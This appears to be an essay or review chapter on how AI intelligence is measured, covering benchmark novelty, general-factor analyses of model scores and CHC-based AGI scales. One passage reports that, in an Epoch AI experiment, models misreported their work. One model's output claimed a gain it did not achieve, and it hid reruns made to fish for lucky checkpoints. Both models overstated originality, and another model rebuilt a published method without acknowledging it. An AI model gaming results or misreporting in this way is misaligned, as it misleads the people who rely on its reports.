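A model that has no proof to copy can still copy the ideas that go into one. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) includes an example found by the mathematician Roman Sauer. Sauer's favourite trick is to replace one kind of geometric object with another from a different branch of mathematics. The model used this trick, and two papers that contain it, to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as they could be. He nevertheless called the solutions "deeply creative".

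Other proofs depart further from earlier work. One concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can tell if any given equation of a certain kind has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions. The model's proof does not need such a formula. Before the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the model had excluded zeros from part of the region where they might have been. The paper on that result describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits all 372 papers with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could put to further use once they understood them.

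### A test of invention

Epoch AI tried to test more directly whether models can come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment. The group chose a recent paper on a method for training LLMs in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method of their own. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

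Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye accounted for this, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model's output stated that it had.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report barely mentioned these reruns, and Sol's report omitted its own. Both reports also overstated how original the methods were.

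Newer models were probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it, but still did not match the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several experiments went badly. A model can therefore be trained on the solution to a research problem and still fail to carry it out. So Sol and Fable 5 may have failed because of weak experimental work as well as a lack of ideas.

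This test is less comparable to the mathematics test than the apparent contrast between their results suggests. OpenAI's model produced results on about 9% of the problems it received. A model with the same success rate on machine learning research problems would usually fail a test with only one problem. Epoch's comparison also used a published human success, and nobody counted the human attempts that had failed.

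A mathematician with a proof checker can also be certain whether each step is right, while someone testing a training method has to wait for a long experiment and then separate a real gain from chance. Marcus suspected that Astra, like other recent models, would do best in fields where answers can be verified, and Epoch's result fits that.

### New answers, new methods and new kinds of task

How these results affect the 2024 verdict depends on what "novel" means. If a task is novel whenever nobody has given the answer before, the verdict was wrong from the start. Gignac and Szodorai cannot have meant this, because a pocket calculator would then count as intelligent for multiplying two long numbers that nobody had multiplied before.

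A stricter standard would require a new method, and the evidence that AI systems can meet it is mixed. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem took an approach that specialists had not found, but Sauer's trick was an old method applied in a new place. Sol and Fable 5 needed to invent a method and failed to. By this standard, the 2024 verdict would still apply to much of what AI systems do, but it would also apply to most people. People can do well on Raven's matrices without inventing a new form of reasoning, and Sauer repeats a common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing.

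Gignac and Szodorai come closest to a third standard, which requires a new kind of task. They want test-takers to have had no practice even with similar problems. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models on a great deal of mathematics, so by this standard a model that proved a famous conjecture would show expertise rather than intelligence. Success on ARC-AGI-3 would be better evidence of intelligence, at least for a model whose developers had not prepared it for such games.

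Applied strictly, though, this standard oddly implies that a mathematician who solved a famous problem after thirty years of work on similar ones would have shown only expertise. Gignac and Szodorai could reply that such a person uses both expertise and intelligence, because practice alone had not enabled anyone else to solve the problem. That reply is sensible, but it would apply equally to a machine that solved the same problem.

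A more workable standard is that a task is novel if the solver has not learned a procedure for completing it. DD and SF had developed such a procedure over 250 hours by the time they reached 68 and 82 digits. No one had a procedure for proving VP ≠ VNP. By this standard, Gignac and Szodorai's 2024 verdict no longer holds for the best systems, although it may still be right about the systems they judged. It also remains a good reason to be cautious about a high score on any test whose questions resemble the training material.

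The digit experiments suggest also checking whether an ability carries over to something the system has not practised. OpenAI's results cover most broad areas of mathematics, but this does not establish transfer. A student who practised separately with digits, letters and pictures would do well on all three without having a better general memory. To rule out separate practice in an LLM, researchers would need to know what its training left out, and companies rarely publish that.

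### The cost of all that training

Gignac and Szodorai's definition, unlike Chollet's, does not count earlier experience against a system. A model that solves a new problem after training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime can therefore meet their definition but score poorly under Chollet's.

Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* gives an example of the opposite kind. Vakde trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on one graphics card, using only ARC puzzles with the test answers hidden. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. o3 scored about twice as high, but on a different set of puzzles and after learning from a vast body of text. Under Chollet's definition, needing so little experience counts strongly in the network's favor. But the network can only do ARC puzzles, and it solved just 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. For Gignac and Szodorai, its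 practice on the same type of puzzle would count against it.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task and treats the relationship as a key measure of efficiency. But cost is a poor measure of experience, since a model can be cheap to run after an enormous amount of training. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to Chollet's idea by counting the moves a player makes. On 96% of the levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person. So within an unfamiliar game, Astra learns at least as efficiently as people do. However, the count begins with the first move, so it leaves out everything Astra and the human players had learned beforehand. To do equally well by Chollet's full definition, a system would have to match Astra's results after no more experience than a person has while growing up.

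## Is there a general factor of intelligence in machines, as there is in people?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern called the positive manifold, so a person's high score on a puzzle test is some evidence of a good vocabulary. A model's success at unfamiliar games or mathematical proofs is a sign of wider ability only if AI systems follow the same pattern.

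Gignac and Szodorai proposed using "artificial general intelligence" as the name for this pattern. Most computer scientists use the term for a level of ability, roughly that of a human. But the positive manifold is found among people at every level of ability, so under this proposal even a set of weak systems could have general intelligence, if the ones that did better on one test also did better on the rest.

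### Models in place of people

Researchers look for a general factor in machines the way psychologists do in people, but with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. They make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, correlate every pair of columns, and extract the dimension that best summarises the correlations.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. Many were slightly altered copies of others, and counting a copy as a separate case is like testing one person twice. Ilić and Gignac discarded near-copies, which left 591 models with scores on 12 tests covering everyday situations, mathematics, history, law, medicine and other subjects.

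Every pair of tests correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people, according to the paper. Some of this difference comes from the tests. An LLM doesn't get tired, so a test can have thousands of questions and very little measurement error. For the six shortest tests, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63. The tests were also more alike than those in a good IQ test, and none of them was spatial. Three sets of factual questions were almost the same test, correlating with one another at 0.98 or 0.99.

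Ilić and Gignac expected to find four broad abilities from CHC theory below the general factor, but that model gave impossible results, including negative variances. They found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with knowledge of particular subjects. They called the general factor "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it was intelligence or achievement. Correlations alone don't show which it is, since students from schools of varying quality would get correlated marks in history, law and medicine too.

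Later studies have also found a general factor in other models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), for example, found one in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks.

### A rise and a possible fall

Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks and the new ones did not exist when the early models came out. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to compare in pairs. All 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82.

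Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, and Krakauer contrasts this with 40 to 60% in people. Part of the difference comes from using only five tests. If five tests correlate with each other at 0.5, as human mental tests typically do, the first component accounts for 60% of the variance. To reach 90%, they have to correlate at about 0.88. The models' scores are therefore much more closely correlated than people's, but the percentages exaggerate the difference.

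Krakauer also divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis for each period, leaving out the science benchmark.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

In the second period, the leading laboratories were all building larger versions of much the same design. The last period includes reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which produce long intermediate text before answering. Krakauer concludes that AI systems are becoming more specialised and not moving towards general intelligence in the psychologists' sense.

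The evidence for a fall is weak. The 64% comes from four models, too few for a significance test, as Krakauer acknowledges. It is also close to the 62.5% that four human mental tests would give if they correlated at 0.5. The drop from 92% to 80% is better supported but still depends on only 15 models. Ceiling effects may explain some of that drop. Once most models answer nearly all the arithmetic questions correctly, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance, so they can't correlate strongly with anything.

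Krakauer looks for further signs of specialisation by subtracting the first component from the scores on the five main benchmarks. Seven of the ten correlations between the remainders are negative, and the average is −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of trade-offs, for example between knowledge and programming, but the subtraction would produce such an average anyway. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average score. Each model's five remainders then add up to roughly zero, and five equally variable quantities that add up to zero always have an average correlation of −0.25.

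The differences between the remaining correlations suggest narrower abilities below the general factor. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). However, no second factor was statistically significant.

### Why the scores would correlate anyway

Models' scores could correlate even if the models had no common ability. Krakauer names three reasons:

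- developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, so old models do badly at everything and new ones do well
- most models learn from much the same internet text
- laboratories know the benchmarks and train their models to do well on them

The first reason alone could produce a strong factor. In Krakauer's data, release date accounts for 47% of the variance in school arithmetic scores and 72% in graduate-level science scores, which correspond to correlations with date of about 0.69 and 0.85. If the two benchmarks were related only through release date, their scores would still correlate at the product of these two correlations, nearly 0.6, which is higher than the average correlation between mental tests in people.

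Psychologists have the same problem when they test children of different ages. If children aged four to twelve took the same tests, almost every ability would correlate with every other, because older children are better at nearly everything. Psychologists therefore compare each child with others of the same age.

Krakauer makes a similar adjustment by predicting each score from the model's release date and keeping only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stay positive and average 0.71, so the steady improvement of models explains only part of the factor.

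Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did the same with newer systems, using a public ranking from 6 July 2026 by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The main analysis covered 96 configurations with scores on 12 benchmarks, where a configuration is one model at one setting, such as how much it reasons before answering. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Release date explained about half of the differences in models' scores on this factor, and adjusting for it reduced the factor's share to 59.6%.

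The size of that reduction is very uncertain. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33, and the fall was 24 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. Zhu also points out that newer models are better, so adjusting for date removes real progress as well as any distortion. The adjustment shows that models released around the same time also differ along a common dimension, but not how much of the original factor was ability.

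Nobody has made a comparable adjustment for training data or for training aimed at benchmarks, because companies publish too little about either. A laboratory with a large budget can train its models separately for mathematics, programming and science, while a poorer one has to do less of all three. Scores on the three would then correlate across laboratories even if training in one skill didn't improve the others. Shared text could also make scores correlate, because many tests would draw on the same learned material, much like the overlapping elements in Thomson's theory of human intelligence.

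### Is the factor just the size of the model?

Larger networks, with more adjustable weights, usually do better on benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's size and its general factor score. Most of the gain in score came below about 10 billion weights.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 groups of problems, from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between groups was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns subtracted the score that each model's size predicted. That is a substantial fall, but 0.48 is still about the average correlation between mental tests in people.

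Kearns's second argument starts from an ordinary factor analysis, which gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. A new statistical model that included size gave three main factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%, and Kearns concludes that the single general factor was illusory. But the new model also rescaled the scores to allow for guessing and for the limits at the top and bottom of each test. When Kearns rescaled the scores but left size out, the three factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. Rescaling was therefore enough to split the dominant factor, and including size made almost no difference. Jensen's reply to Gould also applies here, since dividing a general factor among several others does not remove the correlations that produced it.

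A general ability could be real even if it correlated perfectly with model size. Larger networks may be better at many tasks because they can represent more patterns, in which case size helps explain the ability, just as heart size partly explains a runner's endurance. Size is a rival explanation only if larger models also have something else that raises their scores, such as a bigger budget for training for benchmarks.

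Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, tried to separate some of these influences using answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. Many of the models were modified versions of a few originals, so the sample contains far less information than 4,000 unrelated people would provide. The researchers accounted for who had submitted each model and what kind of further training it had received. A general factor remained, and models' scores on it rose consistently with size. After removing the general factor, they found that size still had an effect on a benchmark of academic knowledge but almost no effect on two reasoning benchmarks.

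Hardy and colleagues also tested whether the benchmarks measure separate things by assigning questions to benchmarks at random and refitting their statistical models. Some of the more flexible models still fitted well, so the real groupings explain only part of the correlation between answers. Two benchmarks with different names may therefore overlap a good deal, which adds to the correlation between them.

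### The choice of tests

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that a single component explained 95% of the variance in 10 models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. This is the highest share in any of these studies, but it comes from one of the narrowest sets of tests. It reflects the similarity of the tasks and is not evidence that skill in cybersecurity is more general than human intelligence.

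A more varied set of tasks should give a weaker factor, because the tasks have less in common. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) combined results for LLM agents from 30 benchmarks and sorted them into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, office work, using websites and desktop programs, and calling software functions. The average success rate of the best agent on each task was 97% for calling software functions but only 57% for office work. Progress has therefore been uneven, but this does not show that the general factor is weak. Office work may be harder, and the models that lead in one group could still lead in the others.

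| Source | Systems | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* | 10 models | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 95% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | 79% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 tests | 66% |

These percentages are only roughly comparable, because some researchers used factor analysis and others used principal components, and because the studies sampled different models. The choice of models affects the result. *BenchScope* (2026), for example, found that only the first two components of a programming benchmark reappeared reliably in different subsets of models.

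### What the factor can and cannot measure

A strong general factor shows that the systems in a sample differ mainly along one dimension, not that any of them has a wide range of abilities. If someone tested pocket calculators of varying quality on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the scores would probably have a very strong general factor, even though the calculators can only do arithmetic.

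A group of very capable systems can also have a weak general factor, or none. If every model could do every task perfectly, their scores would not differ, so there would be no factor. If each were slightly better than the others at something different, the factor would be weak. Krakauer suggests that progress towards AGI should appear as a single component that explains a growing share of the variance. But that share describes a population of systems, and it can fall while every system in it becomes more general.

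The factor is more useful for comparing models. For each of four benchmarks of professional and agent work, Zhu predicted the models' scores from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance and a three-factor summary explained 81%, though the advantage of three factors disappeared with a different family of prediction methods. Someone choosing between models can therefore learn a lot from one overall score, but a test of the actual job may add something.

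Small differences at the top of a ranking are much less reliable. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, after allowing for other influences, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed there. About 90% stayed in the top tenth.

No such ranking includes people. Krakauer gives the weakest of the 19 models a score of 0 and the strongest, o1-preview, a score of 100, which puts GPT-4 at 58. Adding a much stronger model to the sample would have lowered GPT-4's score without any change in GPT-4 itself. IQ is also relative to a population, since a score of 115 means one standard deviation above the average for people of the same age. A model one standard deviation above the average of 591 LLMs stands equally high in its own group, but this does not show whether the model or the person would do better on any particular test.

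Giving people and AI models the same tests would not be enough to put their general factors on one scale. Each factor's weights come from differences within its own group, so a skill that nearly all adults have gets almost no weight in the human factor, even if it is the main difference between strong and weak models. To build a common scale, researchers would have to choose the abilities and their weights on some basis other than these differences.

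## Can a list of human abilities serve as a scale for AI systems?

To put people and machines on one scale, researchers need a list of abilities and a reason for choosing it. Psychologists have such a list for people in Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities in three levels. Since 2025 several groups have used it, or something like it, to compare AI systems with adults one ability at a time.

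### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", meaning the breadth and depth of that adult's abilities. The 33 people who wrote the paper include Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped combine the models of Cattell, Horn and Carroll into one theory.

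"A Definition of AGI" derives ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory and gives each 10% of the total score. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Physical skills and specialist job skills are left out. Each broad ability consists of narrower ones with their own shares. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus count for 2% each.

| Ability (10% each) | Examples | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
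|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | arithmetic, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding a rule, planning a trip | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | reversing a list, comparing two tunes | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
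| Long-term memory retrieval | listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | describing a picture, turning a shape in the mind | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | copying text, reacting to a signal | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities. GPT-5 still scored zero on one, storing new long-term memories. It also got none of the 4% allotted to avoiding invented facts, which is part of the memory retrieval score.

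These scores are out of date. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the project lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on their scores. Some of GPT-5's low marks probably wouldn't apply to the strongest models of late 2026. For instance, GPT-5 scored zero on working out an unstated rule from feedback, which is much of what GPT-6 Astra had to do in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who worked on the definition, gave a 50% chance that an AI system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

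Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and leave the choice of questions and the grading to the tester, so anyone can produce a new score, and developers have no fixed answer key to train a model on. But two graders may disagree about whether a model can do a task and reach different totals, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

The human end of the scale is also uncertain. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral from a calculus course. Many graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area, not anyone with a degree. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 had 57% of a typical educated adult's ability.

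### The choice of list

CHC theory is a good source for a checklist because psychologists built it from a wide range of tests. Developers can use it to identify abilities that exam-style benchmarks leave out, such as remembering yesterday's conversation. But it doesn't determine how much each ability should count toward a machine's total score, and the total depends heavily on those weights.

Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory. If Hendrycks and colleagues had combined storage and retrieval and given the resulting nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61% with the same answers. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another framework that draws on CHC theory, keeps only five of its domains in its measure of generality and deals with memory and speed elsewhere. If Hendrycks and colleagues had left memory and speed out of their list, the same answers would have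 given GPT-5 a score of 77% (46 of the remaining 60 points) and GPT-4 a score of 30%, only slightly more than before.

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the abilities equally to favour breadth, and they call this one of many possible configurations. The choice is reasonable, but it isn't based on studies of minds. The theory can't supply the weights either, because it rests on correlations across people, and Ilić and Gignac did not find the same groups of abilities in LLMs.

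*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) distinguishes three uses of such a score. When the score is used to describe how a system did on certain tasks, the main risks are errors in sampling and marking. If it is used as a prediction, it needs to be tested against new results of the kind it is supposed to predict. Anyone who interprets it as a capacity inside the machine also has to show that the expected relations between tasks hold among artificial systems. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores are reasonable as descriptions, but naming one "working memory" doesn't show that it predicts new results or measures a capacity inside the machine.

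The scale also has a low ceiling for some abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics in 2025, so a later model that proves a famous conjecture can't score any higher. This ceiling is fine for testing whether a system has reached the level of an educated adult, but the scale can't compare two systems that are both past that level.

### What an average hides

A system that scores 80% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth has the same arithmetic mean, 72%, as a system that scores 72% on all ten. If the missing ability is long-term memory, the first system won't remember a user the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar example and warn that their total score could mislead, so they recommend publishing it with the score for each ability, which together form a cognitive profile.

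A geometric mean, calculated by multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root, still gives the even system 72%. It gives the uneven system 0%, because a score of zero makes the whole product zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds a new score on this objection. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential area, and that strength in one area shouldn't make up for failure in another. The measure uses a family of averages:

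Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

Each s is a score for one ability, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the average approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lets strengths offset weaknesses even less. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results as the final score.

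| Model | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | p = −0.5 | Harmonic (p = −1) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point above Hendrycks and colleagues' total.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should also be zero. It is 16% because Fourati replaces each zero with, in effect, a millionth of the full score to keep the mean from being zero. If each zero were replaced with a hundredth instead, the geometric mean would be 39% and the final score about 36%. Nobody can measure a model's memory finely enough to tell a hundredth from a millionth, yet the choice between them changes the final score by 12 points.

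Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than its arithmetic mean is. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on that test. This is weak support, because the percentages belong to unrelated scales and a comparison with so few models could easily come out this way by chance.

The more serious problem is the assumption that every ability on the list is essential. A blind person would score close to zero on visual processing and therefore have a geometric mean close to zero, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence. Fourati could remove vision from the list of essential abilities, but would then need a separate argument for keeping memory on it, which the formula can't provide.

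How much a weakness matters depends on the task. A model that retains nothing from last week can still translate a letter but may be unable to complete a month-long project. The arithmetic mean gives this weakness too little weight for the project, and the geometric mean gives it too much for the letter.

### Percentiles for ten faculties

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten faculties, drawn from cognitive science, neuroscience and psychological testing, and does not combine scores on them into a total. Shane Legg, one of the researchers, had earlier worked with Hutter to propose a single number for the intelligence of any possible agent.

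Eight of the faculties are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of these. The list leaves out speed because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues want testers to record it for every faculty.

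They object that earlier benchmarks, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with people. Under their protocol, a system attempts a broad set of tasks that its developers have not seen, and an independent party checks the tasks and the results. A large group of people then does the same tasks under the same conditions. The group should be demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, the testers report the percentage of these people that the system outperformed.

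Comparing a system with a sample of real adults is better than comparing it with an imagined well-educated adult, because anyone can check who took part. The results are also easier to interpret, since "better than 70% of adults at planning" has a clear meaning. But a percentile does not show how large a difference is. If nearly all adults get between 98% and 100% on questions about everyday objects, a machine that gets 97% will be near the bottom, though it rarely makes a mistake. Every system that beats the whole sample also gets the same percentile, even if some are much better than others.

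Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median on even one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and would probably struggle with some real tasks. They say a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many settings.

By this standard, most people have significant weaknesses too. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Abilities correlate in people, so the actual proportion is higher. It would be one in eleven if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and the scores were normally distributed. Reaching the median on all ten faculties is therefore much harder than the word "median" suggests, and a machine could fall short of it while having a better profile than most adults.

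The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Good tests existed for parts of perception, problem solving and world knowledge, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They said they were working with academics to fill those gaps. Until then, the framework is a plan for measuring AI systems and can't rank them.

### Tools and surrounding software

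Someone who tests an AI system has to decide what counts as part of it, because companies release models with instructions, search tools and a harness. Burnell and colleagues would test the model and these additions together. They argue that outsiders often can't separate the parts, and that results for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the product behaves.

They admit the awkward consequence that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. They compare this to deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The effect can be large, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows. On DeepMind's scale, better surrounding software could move a system past a large part of the human sample without any change to the model.

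Tools can also change which ability a task tests. A question about a historical event tests memory in someone sitting an exam, but only internet search in a system that looks up the answer. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving the people in the sample the same tools as the system. Both then have the same access, but a person who can't program gains nothing from being allowed to run code, and a model can read many more search results in a minute than a person can.

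Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength hides a weakness. A model that can't store memories may reread a long record of past work, and one that recalls facts unreliably may search for them. They would prefer a real memory system, perhaps a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience.

Their objection is strong where the workaround fails, but weaker where it succeeds. They say that rereading takes a lot of computation and breaks down on tasks that build up days or weeks of context, and a tester can check this with longer tasks. But their own memory test includes summarizing a novel's ending that the user shared the day before. An agent that saved good notes could pass, and so could a forgetful person with a notebook. A critic who denies that the agent remembers has to require a certain kind of inner process,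 which goes beyond the tasks on the list.

A tester can reasonably allow the tools or forbid them, as long as they report which they did. A hospital planning to buy a complete product needs results with the tools, while a researcher studying what training did to a model needs results without them. In either case, the profile describes a particular setup, and people should not quote it as a fact about the model alone.

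### Rating the tasks

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) start with the tasks instead. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they rate how much of each ability a task requires and then find the level that a system can handle. *Nature* published a later version on 1 April 2026 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

They use 18 scales. Each starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, though the current version groups together everything from level 5 up. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. Another rates how unusual a task is, because a model may have seen common tasks in training. The last rates volume, which depends on how long a competent person would need to do the task. Ten easy additions take longer than one and allow more mistakes, but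 they don't require a better grasp of arithmetic.

A well-known puzzle about false beliefs shows how the ratings work. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Where will Sally look for it when she returns? This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o, an LLM from OpenAI, produced the 289,944 ratings this required. To check them, five people rated a sample and resolved their disagreements, and GPT-4o's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.86 on average. The agreement suggests that people can understand the scales, though the model and the five people may have made some of the same mistakes.

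To find a system's level on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They plot the success rate against the level of demand and fit a curve of this general form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d)))

Here d is the demand of the question, a is the system's ability, and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. A system's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B, an LLM from Meta, had an ability of 4.3. If k were 1.5, it would succeed on about 88% of questions at level 3 and 26% at level 5.

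Unlike an average score, this ability doesn't depend on the test's mix of easy and hard questions. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if the test repeated each level 5 question 500 times, Llama's average would drop below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The ability also doesn't depend on which other models took the test, as a score on a general factor does.

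The method can explain a failure as well as record it. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a task requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it has only level 2 of the second ability and the task requires level 4. Its strength in the third ability doesn't help. The method avoids the choice between an arithmetic and a geometric mean, since a weakness in an ability matters only when a task requires that ability.

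For their best predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a small statistical model on one LLM's past results. Its inputs are the 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer is to guess. According to Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the Nature version by one of the institutions involved, predictions for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B were about 88% accurate on new tasks. How good that is depends on how often the models succeed, since always predicting success would be 80% accurate for a model that got 80% of the questions right. The method did outperform other ways of predicting results, and in the 2025 version its advantage was greatest on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks.

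The ratings also help explain why people disagree about whether LLMs can reason. Benchmarks with "reasoning" in their names range from simple problems to ones that combine advanced logic with specialist knowledge. Microsoft reports that a single model can score above 90% on the easier benchmarks and below 15% on the harder ones, so two researchers could cite these results for opposite conclusions about its ability.

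Zhou and colleagues still had to choose a list, which they adapted from research on human abilities, animal cognition and AI. They left out working memory and processing speed, which they consider uninformative for AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give those two abilities 20% of their total. In the supplement to the Nature version, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that every such list reflects a culture, partly because people have to be able to understand it. But unlike an equally weighted total, their list can be checked by how well it predicts, since a list that left out something important should predict badly.

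The results so far cover 15 LLMs and text questions. The scales could in principle apply to people too, because the ratings describe the questions and not who answers them. But a person's level would mean the same as a machine's only if the questions made the same demands on both. A level 4 chemistry question may require reasoning from a student but only recall from a model trained on a similar answer. The scale for unusual tasks is meant to account for this, but GPT-4o estimates how common a question is without access to other models' training text.

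### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop trying to measure intelligence in AI systems. They separate three assumptions that often go together:

- a good system should do well on many kinds of task (generality)
- a fixed set of tasks can show how capable a system is (stability)
- a real property called intelligence explains success on those tasks (realism)

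They keep only the assumption of generality. An engineer can make a robot good at handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence". If the engineer tests only handball and badminton, the robot may not be able to play polo.

Their basic definition is

E(M) = Σ Q(t) × f(M, t)

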